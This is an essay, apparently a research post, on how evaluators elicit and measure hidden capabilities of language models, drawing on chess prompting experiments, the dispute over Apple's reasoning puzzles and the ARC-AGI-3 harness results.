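This is strong evidence against the behavioural account, at least for these models. The researchers do not seem to have supplied the skill themselves, since they only added more "blue", which the plain prompt had already asked for. If an intervention could produce the skill by itself, it should also have succeeded before 6,000 steps.

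It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. Park and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis about generative models in general and acknowledge that their setup is simple. The hidden skill was a combination of two properties that the model already drew correctly, whereas many dangerous tasks involve long sequences of decisions. The researchers also knew which internal component represented "blue", and they could use a classifier to check whether a picture was right. Nobody knows which component of a language model, if any, corresponds to finding a new type of security flaw. The closest evidence from language models is probably the OLMo result, where less demanding tests also detected abilities earlier in training, though only on simple tasks. The image experiment shows that a model can have a skill that no ordinary prompt brings out, but not how often this happens in language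 models.

### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning already accept a better account than the behavioural one, which is that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the settings for sampling text and the software around the model. This definition gives the right answer for the blue circles and for Brainfuck, but it still counts the model that outputs 57 on command as able to add.

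They therefore add a requirement, so that a model counts as able to do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. For short, they say that a model producing such output is "trying", which doesn't imply that it has intentions or makes an effort.

An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. For example, if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding will change its answer from 57 to 58, but a model following an instruction to output 57 will still answer 57. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and scores the rest.

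On Harding and Sharadin's view, elicitation methods can help in different ways. Worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. The view also explains refusals, because post-training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests makes it try them less often but leaves its ability to carry them out mostly intact.

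A model may also fail to use a skill because nothing tells it what the task is. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that uses no human labels on pairs of poems. The poem that mentioned the sun counted as the better one, but the model, Llama 70B, was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than random guessing, although a model of that size can almost certainly spot the word "sun".

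The conditional account has problems of its own:

- The test for trying suits short answers. If we reword a request for a computer program, we usually get a different program, so a strict version of the test would reject almost every long output. Harding and Sharadin admit that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input matters.
- Behaviour may not reveal what a failed output was directed at. A broken Brainfuck program could be a bad attempt at the problem or an imitation of what Brainfuck looks like. They suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model to decide, which is hard to do for a large one.
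- Throwing away failures is risky. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious.
- A model might never try. Suppose post-training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt a harmful task. It may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do the task.

Harding and Sharadin suggest solving the last problem by counting only actions that the model has some real probability of taking. I think a risk assessor should be reluctant to accept this, because someone who steals the model can fine-tune it, and Harding and Sharadin themselves note that fine-tuning easily undoes this kind of training.

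### Capability as a function

*Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. The relative account agrees, and makes the configuration part of the claim:

*C*(*M*, *T*, *E*, *B*)

Elicited performance is the expected score of model *M* on task *T* when evaluators use elicitation procedure *E* with budget *B*. The procedure includes the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning. The budget covers compute and the evaluators' time.

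To define the elicitation gap, we also need to say which procedures are feasible. Let *F* be the set of procedures that the relevant people, such as a group of attackers, could carry out within budget *B*. If the original test used procedure *E*₀ and budget *B*₀, its elicitation gap is

*G* = max *C*(*M*, *T*, *E*, *B*) − *C*(*M*, *T*, *E*₀, *B*₀),

where the maximum is over all procedures *E* in *F*.

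The size of the gap depends heavily on *F*. Take GPT-5.4's first score of 2.5% in Brainfuck. If *F* contains only prompts, repeated attempts and feedback from running the programs, the known gap is about 4 points. It is about 34 points if *F* also includes coding tools but rules out writing Brainfuck by way of another language, and about 96 points if anything goes. All three are lower bounds. (Evaluators who try many procedures should also retest the winner on new questions, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.)

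The budget matters most for skills that a model has only weakly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a problem, one below which success is practically impossible and one above which it is reliable. Suppose that a model is in between, with a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

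1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model's chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt is one in a thousand, someone who asks once will almost certainly conclude that it can't do the task. With a thousand attempts and a way to recognise a success, they would have a 63% chance of getting one.

With no limits on *F* or *B*, every skill would count as present. Even the random program would eventually produce any given text, but a budget rules this out. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance per attempt is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. A budget doesn't rule out a prompt that contains the answer, because such a prompt uses almost none of it.

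We could try to allow only help that removes an obstacle. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that someone with a brain lesion may know how to speak English but be unable to, and says that in such cases removing the impediment would be enough to restore the ability. This rule works well when the obstacle is a confusing answer format or a missing tool. But the paper counts practice as a way to remove an impediment, and people also learn new things through practice. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty, because it can remove an obstacle or teach the model a new skill.

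For risk assessment, it is more practical to let the threat determine *F*. If the attackers don't know how to make a pathogen, a prompt that explains how isn't in *F*, and a score obtained with it doesn't count. *F* includes a coding harness if they can download it, whether or not we would say that the skill belongs to the model alone.

The main objection to the relative account is that it records scores without explaining them. GPT-5.4's prompted scores were no guide to how well it would do with tools, but someone who believed that the model was competent at programming in general, and was struggling mainly with Brainfuck's bookkeeping, might have guessed it. Forecasting needs explanations of this kind, so the ideas of competence and trying are still useful to evaluators as hypotheses about why a score is low.

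### The same model on three accounts

Suppose a model gets 10 out of 100 base-9 sums right when we ask plainly, and 85 right when we first show it five worked sums.

On the behavioural account, the model can add in base 9 when given examples and can't when asked without them. This is true, but it doesn't determine which result we should report as the model's capability.

On the conditional account, we should look at the wrong answers. For 27 + 62, the right answer is 100 in base 9 and 111 in base 8. If the model answers 89 in both cases, it is adding in base 10, so these failures aren't attempts at the task and don't count against it. If its answers change with the base but are still wrong, it is trying and failing. Either way, the model can add in base 9 on this account, because under some conditions it tries and reliably succeeds (if 85% counts as reliable and it isn't copying from the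 examples). We can't tell from this account whether the examples reminded the model of a method or taught it one.

On the relative account, the capability is 10% with a plain prompt and 85% with five examples. If the people we are worried about could write those examples, the elicitation gap of the plain test is at least 75 points. Anyone could write them for base 9, but no one could write them for an undiscovered type of security flaw, so in that case the prompt with five examples is not in *F*. The model might still have the skill, but evaluators would have to find another way to elicit it.

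## Why prompting and agent software fail on unfamiliar tasks

Evaluators usually bring out a skill by explaining the task to the model, showing it solved examples and giving it suitable tools. This works best when they already know what success looks like and the developer has trained the model on similar requests. On an unfamiliar task, they may put the question in a form that the model doesn't connect with what it knows, or recommend a method that suits people better than models. There may be no solved examples to show. And if the model fails every time, the evaluators can't tell whether a change to the prompt brought it closer to succeeding.

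The form of the question can matter a great deal even when the skill itself is very familiar, as chess shows.

### An old model that outplayed newer ones at chess

*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reports that until September 2023, a machine learning model could play chess well only if its designers had built it for games. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it gets, whereas a chat model replies to messages. When users gave it the record of an unfinished game, it continued with good moves. It played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good amateur.

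In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight had 13 language models play against the lowest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. Dynomight prompted each model to play as a grandmaster and listed the moves so far. *Apparently, LLMs are really bad at playing chess* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that the small model Llama 3.2 3B lost all 50 of its games and that much larger open models did only slightly better. OpenAI's chat models, including GPT-4o, also played badly. But the older GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct kept winning even when Dynomight made Stockfish stronger.

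OpenAI's models have seen a lot of chess, so a lack of it in the training data can't explain GPT-4o's result. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) supposed that language models have at most seen some "chess-adjacent texts". But *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that 4% of the documents OpenAI's davinci-002 model generated from nothing were chess games. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes an OpenAI paper that describes the games in GPT-4's training data as move lists from players rated 1800 or higher. The chess in these models' training data was mostly game records, and rarely chat messages asking for one move.

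Dynomight then looked for prompts that would help. According to Willison, GPT-4o ended up almost as good as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and two changes helped most:

- Dynomight put three examples in the prompt, each with a list of moves and a valid reply.
- Dynomight had the model repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own.

Willison suggests that repeating the moves helps the model reconstruct the state of the board. Repetition may also help because the new move then follows an unbroken game record, as it would in the training data. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found those results less convincing than the prompting results.

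*Rauno's Shortform* lists four explanations that Dynomight proposed after the first experiment. One was that large models can play chess until training on instructions destroys the ability. This can't be true of GPT-4o, because it recovered with three examples, which are far too few to teach chess. Another was that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had trained on more chess than the others. A similar explanation, too little chess in training, probably applies to other companies' models, none of which had shown any talent for chess by then. Their base models, the versions from before post-training, played about as badly as their chat models, as we would expect if they had little hidden skill. However, a reader pointed out that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction instead of a game to continue, so that test may also have underestimated them.

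An evaluator who had seen only the first experiment would have rated GPT-4o and Llama about the same, even though GPT-4o needed a better prompt and Llama probably needed more training on chess.

### How post-training ties a skill to a format

The chess results suggest that post-training can narrow the range of settings in which a skill appears. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* tested this in a more controlled experiment with the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers stopped recorded games at random points and asked the model for the next move. They counted illegal moves and used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much each legal move worsened the player's position.

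Small changes to the prompt had large and strange effects. Repeating the task at the end of the prompt helped a lot, but including examples of the move format made results much worse. Among the prompts that nearly always produced a correctly formatted move, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. When given a game record whose heading announced a world championship match, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

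These differences are larger than they look, because a player must make many legal moves in a row to finish a game. If errors are independent, a player with a 5% error rate has a 13% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row, while a player with a 0.25% error rate has a 90% chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt. The versions that received the whole game in one message became about equally good. Those that received the same information move by move, as alternating user and assistant messages, also improved but stayed clearly worse. No fine-tuned version made legal moves as reliably as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, although with the best prompts the chat model's legal moves were about as good.

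Several readers thought the title claimed too much. The fine-tuning may have been too short, and OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small part of the model. A commenter on Dynomight's first post took an OpenAI employee's remark to mean that about 100 training examples brought GPT-3.5 in chat mode up to the completion model's level. The experiment is still good evidence that the format of a question can hide a skill and that a first attempt at fine-tuning may not fix this. It is weaker evidence that post-training is the cause, because the researchers compared two finished products rather than one model before and after post-training. They say that either the chat format or the chat training could be the cause.

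Chen and Jumelet tested Gemma 4's grammar before and after post-training. Post-training lowered its score by ten points when they used its probabilities, but by only two when they asked it directly, so evaluators who used only the probabilities would have missed some of its grammatical ability.

Developers notice and correct such losses on familiar tasks because customers complain or a benchmark score drops. On an unfamiliar task, they may have no older model or standard format to show that anything is missing.

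Today's best models play chess well. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models struggled to finish games or to beat a weak opponent consistently, but that models trained to reason before answering did clearly better. A small leaderboard from late 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, estimates Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, with a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449 after 13 games. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro is at 2178 after 18 games and Gemini 4 Argon at 2124 after six. The low ends of these models' intervals are all above 1800, though ratings from different pools of players are only roughly comparable. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from more chess in training and how much from better reasoning.

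### The model answers as a person would

A language model first learns to predict what people write, so by default its answer resembles what the likely author of the text would have written. This is useful when that author is an expert, but a handicap when the author is a beginner or when no person could do the task.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists imitating humans as one habit that can make a model underperform on a test. For example, a model asked how many tokens (the pieces of text it processes) are in a sentence may guess as a person would, even if it tracks the number internally.

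The GPT-3.5 experiment provides some evidence of imitation. The model was markedly better at finding the best next move in games between strong players (rated at least 1800) than in games between weak ones (below 1400). Instructing it to play at a rating of 2000 made almost no difference. The model seems to have used the moves, much more than the prompt, to infer what sort of player to imitate.

Another explanation is that positions from weak players' games were less familiar to GPT-3.5, if its training data left those games out, as GPT-4's did. To separate the two explanations, we could give the model the same position twice, once after a sensible series of moves and once after a clumsy one. If the model imitates the player, it should choose worse moves after the clumsy series. This test isn't perfect either, because clumsy series are also rarer and so less familiar to the model.

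Reinforcement learning reduces imitation because it rewards answers that succeed, whether or not they resemble a person's. Redwood Research argues that training will probably remove a bad habit if the model is as likely to show it in training as in the test, but may have no effect on a habit that appears mostly in the test. The argument is about models trained to help with any request, but it also applies to models rewarded for success. A model that has practised millions of programming problems has had many chances to stop programming like an average person. On a kind of task it was never rewarded for, it has had no such chance and may fall back on what a person would have done.

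### Strategies that nobody thinks to suggest

Evaluators tend to give a model advice that they would find helpful themselves. One of the two best pieces of advice for GPT-4o in chess was to recite the whole game before every move, which a chess coach would never tell a pupil to do. Dynomight compared searching for such prompts to programming with an undocumented interface, where nothing makes sense but some calls do amazing things if every detail is right.

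The same is true of agents. Redwood Research give an example from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which both people and AI agents can check their score as they work. The agents checked about eight times as often as the human experts and also explored huge branching trees of reasoning. This makes sense for a system that works fast, doesn't get bored and is worse at judging which ideas are promising. Training those agents to work like the experts might have made them perform worse.

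The coding agents that wrote Python programs to print Brainfuck code are a more recent example, because few people would think to learn the language that way.

These agents found the strategy by themselves, so evaluators may not have to guess the right one if they give a strong model general tools and enough time. Redwood Research also suggests that reinforcement learning could explore strategies thoroughly, but warns that some tasks have too many to search. The agents could also run a Brainfuck program and see immediately whether it worked. In a biology laboratory, where an experiment takes a week, a model can't try many unusual strategies, so it depends more on what the evaluators suggest.

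Evaluators can also overlook a whole skill. Some users of GPT-4's base model have said that it recognised them from their prose. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried it as a writing assistant. He set up a conversation in which an AI was supposed to help him, but the AI character kept saying that the text was by Drexler. Another user, a fairly well-known programmer, gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds, it generated a link, containing her name, to where she kept her drafts.

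It isn't surprising that a text predictor would learn to do this, since knowing who is writing helps it predict what comes next. But nobody had asked it to identify anyone, and the usual evaluation, a list of questions with known answers, would not have led evaluators to the skill. Post-training may also hide it. Developers train chat models not to make things up, and a model trained this way may decline to name an author on slight evidence even if its guess would be right.

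These anecdotes are weak evidence of how good the model was, partly because they don't include a count of the times it named the wrong person. Drexler has also published a great deal on unusual subjects, so the model may have recognized him more by his topic than by his style. A controlled test would use unpublished passages by many writers, some famous and some obscure, on subjects they don't normally write about. It would count wrong guesses as well as right ones, and compare a base model with the chat model made from it. The anecdotes do show that a skill useful for unmasking anonymous writers can be discovered by accident, in open-ended use, without being on any evaluator's list.

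### Too few people who can demonstrate the task

If evaluators don't know how to describe a task to a model, they can show it demonstrations by someone who does the task well. But few people can do unfamiliar tasks well, and their time is expensive. Redwood Research points out that if evaluators can afford only a handful of demonstrations, fine-tuning on them may not be enough to bring out the model's skill.

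How many demonstrations a model needs depends on what it has to learn from them. Redwood Research note that very few examples are needed to stop a model refusing requests, because "don't refuse" is a simple rule. Three examples greatly improved GPT-4o's chess, probably because they also only had to show something simple, that the answer should continue the game. Three worked examples in Brainfuck did not help GPT-5.4. They could show what a correct program looks like, but the model still had to keep track of the memory cells itself.

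So a few demonstrations are enough when the model nearly has the skill in usable form and only has to recognise the task. When it has the parts of a skill but has never put them together, it may need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and hardly any exist for such tasks. For example, the few people who could demonstrate a dangerous laboratory procedure may be unwilling to write it down, or the law may forbid them to.

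Evaluators with too few experts can compensate by giving each one more time. Redwood Research observes that a person can spend a week producing an action that an agent generates in five minutes. This yields better demonstrations but fewer of them, and it doesn't help if the expert's careful method is the wrong one for the model.

### Why a score of zero is hard to improve

Evaluators improve a prompt or a harness by trial and error. They make a change, run the test again and keep the change if the score goes up. This requires some successes to count. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, depends heavily on the success rate *p*. With 64 attempts it comes to:

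| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | about 300 |
| 1 in 20 | 96% | 59 |

Suppose that a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and an evaluator finds a prompt that raises the success rate to one in 1,000. If the evaluator tests the old and new prompts with 64 attempts each, there is a 93% chance that both score zero, and the evaluator will probably discard the new prompt as useless. If the model had started at one success in 20, the same tenfold improvement would have raised its score from about three successes to 32, and the evaluator would easily have noticed.

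More attempts would solve this in principle, but agents are expensive to run. At $5 per attempt, 59 attempts cost about $300 and 30,000 cost $150,000. Each amount pays for a good chance of seeing one success with one prompt, and a search may involve dozens.

A model that completes a task only once in 10,000 attempts may still get through each part of it fairly often. Suppose a task has eight stages, all of which have to go right, and the model gets through each one 32% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.32^8, or about one in 10,000. If its success rate on every stage rose to 69%, it would complete the task about one time in 20. But an evaluator who raises only one stage to 69% will improve the overall rate to about one in 4,600, and will almost certainly still see no successes. To see any progress, the evaluator would have to fix several stages at once without knowing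 whether any of the fixes worked.

One remedy is to score each stage of a task separately. In chess, a prompt can reduce a model's illegal moves even if the model still loses every game, and the GPT-3.5 experiment compared prompts on that basis. For a network break-in, evaluators can check whether the model found the vulnerable machine, then whether it got in, and so on. But for tasks that nobody has done, they have to guess the stages. If they guess wrong, they may discard a prompt that leads the model towards a better route, because that prompt lowers the score on the stages they expected.

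Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since it can only reward successes that occur. We can't tell from 64 failures in a row whether the model would succeed once in 10,000 attempts or never.

### Do newer models still need this much help?

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models need less careful prompting. The trend was already visible with those two. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a "magic prompt" that greatly improved GPT-3.5's chess. GPT-4 also needed the prompt to play legally at first, but a few months later it could play legally for a long time without it. In the grammar tests, direct questions hurt the performance of the older Llama 3 far more than that of Gemma 4. If this continues, evaluators might soon be able to ask a plain question and trust the answer.

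That seems right about wording, but not about tools, memory and budget. Among 2026 models, GPT-5.4 still needed tools to solve most of the Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games once its harness let it remember more. In both cases the model understood the instructions, but the test setup lacked something the model needed to carry them out.

The impression that new models need little prompting also comes mostly from everyday requests. Developers train on these, so a plain question works. The habit of imitating people, the dependence on a format and the lack of demonstrations should all stop being problems first where there is the most training. Progress on everyday requests is therefore poor evidence of progress on tasks that developers never trained for, or avoided on purpose.

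It is also hard to know that a model needs no help on a given task. This requires comparing its score from a plain prompt with the best score anyone can get, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar task. With chess, people became suspicious only because GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played much better than supposedly superior models. According to Willison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was the last completion model that OpenAI still offered by late 2024, so outsiders could not have run the same comparison on GPT-4o.

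Even where the objection is correct, it doesn't help a forecaster much. Someone who tested GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 at chess with plain prompts would have seen a large improvement, but part of it was skill that GPT-3.5 already had and that only appeared with the right prompt.

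## How evaluators tell a missing skill from poor elicitation

An evaluator can't tell from a score of zero why a model failed, but a few extra experiments can rule out some of the reasons. None of these experiments is conclusive, so it makes sense to start with the easiest ones.

Before testing the model further, the evaluator should check whether every problem has a solution, whether the grader accepts correct answers, and whether a lucky guess could pass. Ten members of the public tried each puzzle game in *ARC-AGI-3*, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The designers also had a program play at random, and they wanted it to win at most once in 10,000 tries, except on the introductory levels.

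### Understanding, component steps and easier versions

The easiest check on the model is whether it understands the task. An evaluator can ask it to restate the goal, or use a comprehension check like the one Wu and colleagues added to their sums in unusual bases. If the model fails, the evaluator has learned little about the skill and should reword the task. The exception is a task like the ARC-AGI-3 games, where working out the goal is part of the skill. If the model passes, the wording is probably not the problem, though a model can understand a task and still be unable to do it.

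Reading a model's reasoning is another way to check its understanding, but it can mislead. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on reflection. GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but never used it in its plans, and kept guessing that the game might be something like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble turning its observations into a theory. But the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, which would also make a player keep starting over, so the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the failure.

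Next, the evaluator tests the component steps one at a time, giving the model the correct result of all earlier steps. *LEAD* (2026) does this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The prompt contains the best strategy and the current position, and the model must give the next move and the resulting position. The evaluator can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or chose the right one but recorded it incorrectly.

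If the model fails a step even in isolation, the evaluator can run the other checks on that step. If it passes every step, the evaluator can multiply the success rates to predict its score on the whole task. A score much lower than predicted suggests that the model loses something between steps, such as its place in the plan. Neither result shows that the model would have divided the task this way itself. For example, an agent that writes Python to generate Brainfuck code skips most of the steps that a Brainfuck programmer would list.

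Testing a model on an easier or more familiar version of a task is useful because the evaluator can change one thing at a time. If a model solves a problem in Python but fails it in Brainfuck, the difficulty is the language rather than the problem. If it also fails the easier version, it is more likely to lack the skill, though the test could be at fault. Passing the easier version doesn't show that the skill extends beyond it, because the model may just be recalling a well-known answer.

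### Hints, attempts and harnesses

Hints work best as an increasingly detailed series, starting with a general reminder, then a relevant fact, the method, and part of a solution. If a small hint produces a large gain, the model probably had most of the skill already, as GPT-4o did when three examples made it good at chess. If the model needs the whole method, the hint may have supplied the skill. If even the method doesn't help, the model is failing for some reason other than not knowing the method. The evaluator should test each hint on new problems, so that the model can't copy the answer from the hint.

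More attempts can reveal a skill that the model has but uses unreliably, provided that someone can recognise a success. After *k* independent failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 3/*k*, or roughly 5% after 64 attempts. This limit applies only to the prompt and harness used, and a success rate below it could still be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

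Allowing the model to write more in each attempt can also help, but only if it uses the extra length. The evaluator should therefore check how much the model wrote as well as how much it was allowed to write.

The last check is to run the model in another harness. If the score rises, either the old harness was limiting the model or the new one is doing part of the task for it. If the score doesn't rise, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, because a harness not yet tried might still raise it. Fine-tuning is a stronger check, but it can teach the model the skill it is meant to test for.

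Researchers have argued in public about most of these checks, first over a set of puzzles and then over ARC-AGI-3.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models trained to reason at length stop working once a puzzle gets big enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

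- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg on the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
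- In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

The models did well on small puzzles and worse on larger ones, until their accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly far below their length limits.

Shojaee and colleagues ran several of the checks themselves. The models still failed on the largest puzzles when given extra attempts. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help either. The model only had to carry it out, but it failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills and were poor at following logical steps.

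The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's main objections are that the solutions were too long to write out, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the models could solve large Hanoi puzzles if they were allowed to answer with a program.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. When the boat holds three people, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. They dropped those cases in a revised version and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

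The objection about length is much weaker. Lawsen allows 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Most models collapsed before nine, and an eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models stopped early rather than running out of tokens, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40.

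For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were very accurate, though he says he ran too few trials for good statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning, not tool use. I think they are right that reciting a textbook program doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves itself. But if the concern is whether the disks will get moved, a model that can write and run the program can move them.

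Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time from the current position, so the length of the answer was unlikely to be the obstacle. The model still began to struggle at about eight disks. Two copies taking turns began to struggle at four. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

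Gemini did far better on River Crossing puzzles that had solutions. It had trouble with four and five pairs when the boat held three people, but it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four. The 100-pair puzzle has an easy pattern in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of how hard these puzzles are.

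Why would a model that manages five disks fail at eight? One explanation is that small mistakes add up. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and can't recover from an error, it completes the puzzle with probability *p*^(2^*n* − 1):

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
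| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

A solver whose skill never changes would therefore also collapse over a few disks. In the most recent retest, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt declines. They expected genuine reasoning to degrade gradually, so they took the abruptness as a sign of brittle pattern matching. But they also give the formula above, which predicts an abrupt decline whether or not the reasoning is genuine.

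*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea of accumulating errors more directly. It keeps the Tower of Hanoi at 10 disks, shuffles the disk labels so a memorised solution is useless, and asks for only the first *c* moves. Accuracy collapses as *c* grows, matching the prediction of the paper's model of small random errors. The paper concludes that the language models' reasoning did not fail.

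A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results, though. If the first mistake with eight disks comes at around move 40, the model makes about one mistake in 40 moves. At that rate, it would finish the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always finished it. Claude also got past move 100 with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. It seems to make more mistakes per move when there are more disks to keep track of.

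To rule out unlucky sampling, Shojaee and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, so chance didn't cause the failure, but the model can still err whenever the most probable token is wrong.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Gary Marcus took the study as a severe blow to language models, but he conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Most of us would not conclude that those people can't reason. On this puzzle, the evidence fits models that know the method but can't reliably carry it out by hand, a real weakness that mostly disappears when they can run code.

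### What the harness contributed to ARC-AGI-3 scores

The ARC-AGI-3 games test nearly the opposite of what the Tower of Hanoi tests, because the player starts without a method. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games.

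The common claim that people solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

To score a level, the human baseline's number of actions is divided by the model's and the result is squared, with a cap for players who beat the baseline comfortably. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the official test stops the model at that number of actions. Later levels also count for more, so a model can complete some levels and still have a very low total.

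The official harness gave models no tools and, apart from a limited record of the game, only the notes that they wrote in their replies. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with this harness and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%, between Opus 4.6's 0.50% in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September. ARC Prize also tested Astra with what it calls the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets long. Astra's scores depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers asked for:

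| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning usually helped a lot on the standard harness and hardly at all on the adapter. But on the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without it, Astra reasoned more in its visible replies, and the harness kept only those replies.

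People drew very different conclusions from these numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a popular comparison that TNW itself had published, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

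OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), presents 99.9% as the benchmark's ceiling. In its earlier post, OpenAI had argued that its models are trained to work with access to their past reasoning, and that evaluators should test them as they run in its products.

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim it is a general intelligence.

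I think the adapter mostly revealed a skill rather than supplying one. It contains nothing about the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, which every human tester could do. If memory were enough, earlier models should have done well with it too, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games when OpenAI gave it much the same features. Astra also scored far higher than Sol when both used the standard harness. So Astra is much better than Sol, and the standard harness hid part of what Astra could do.

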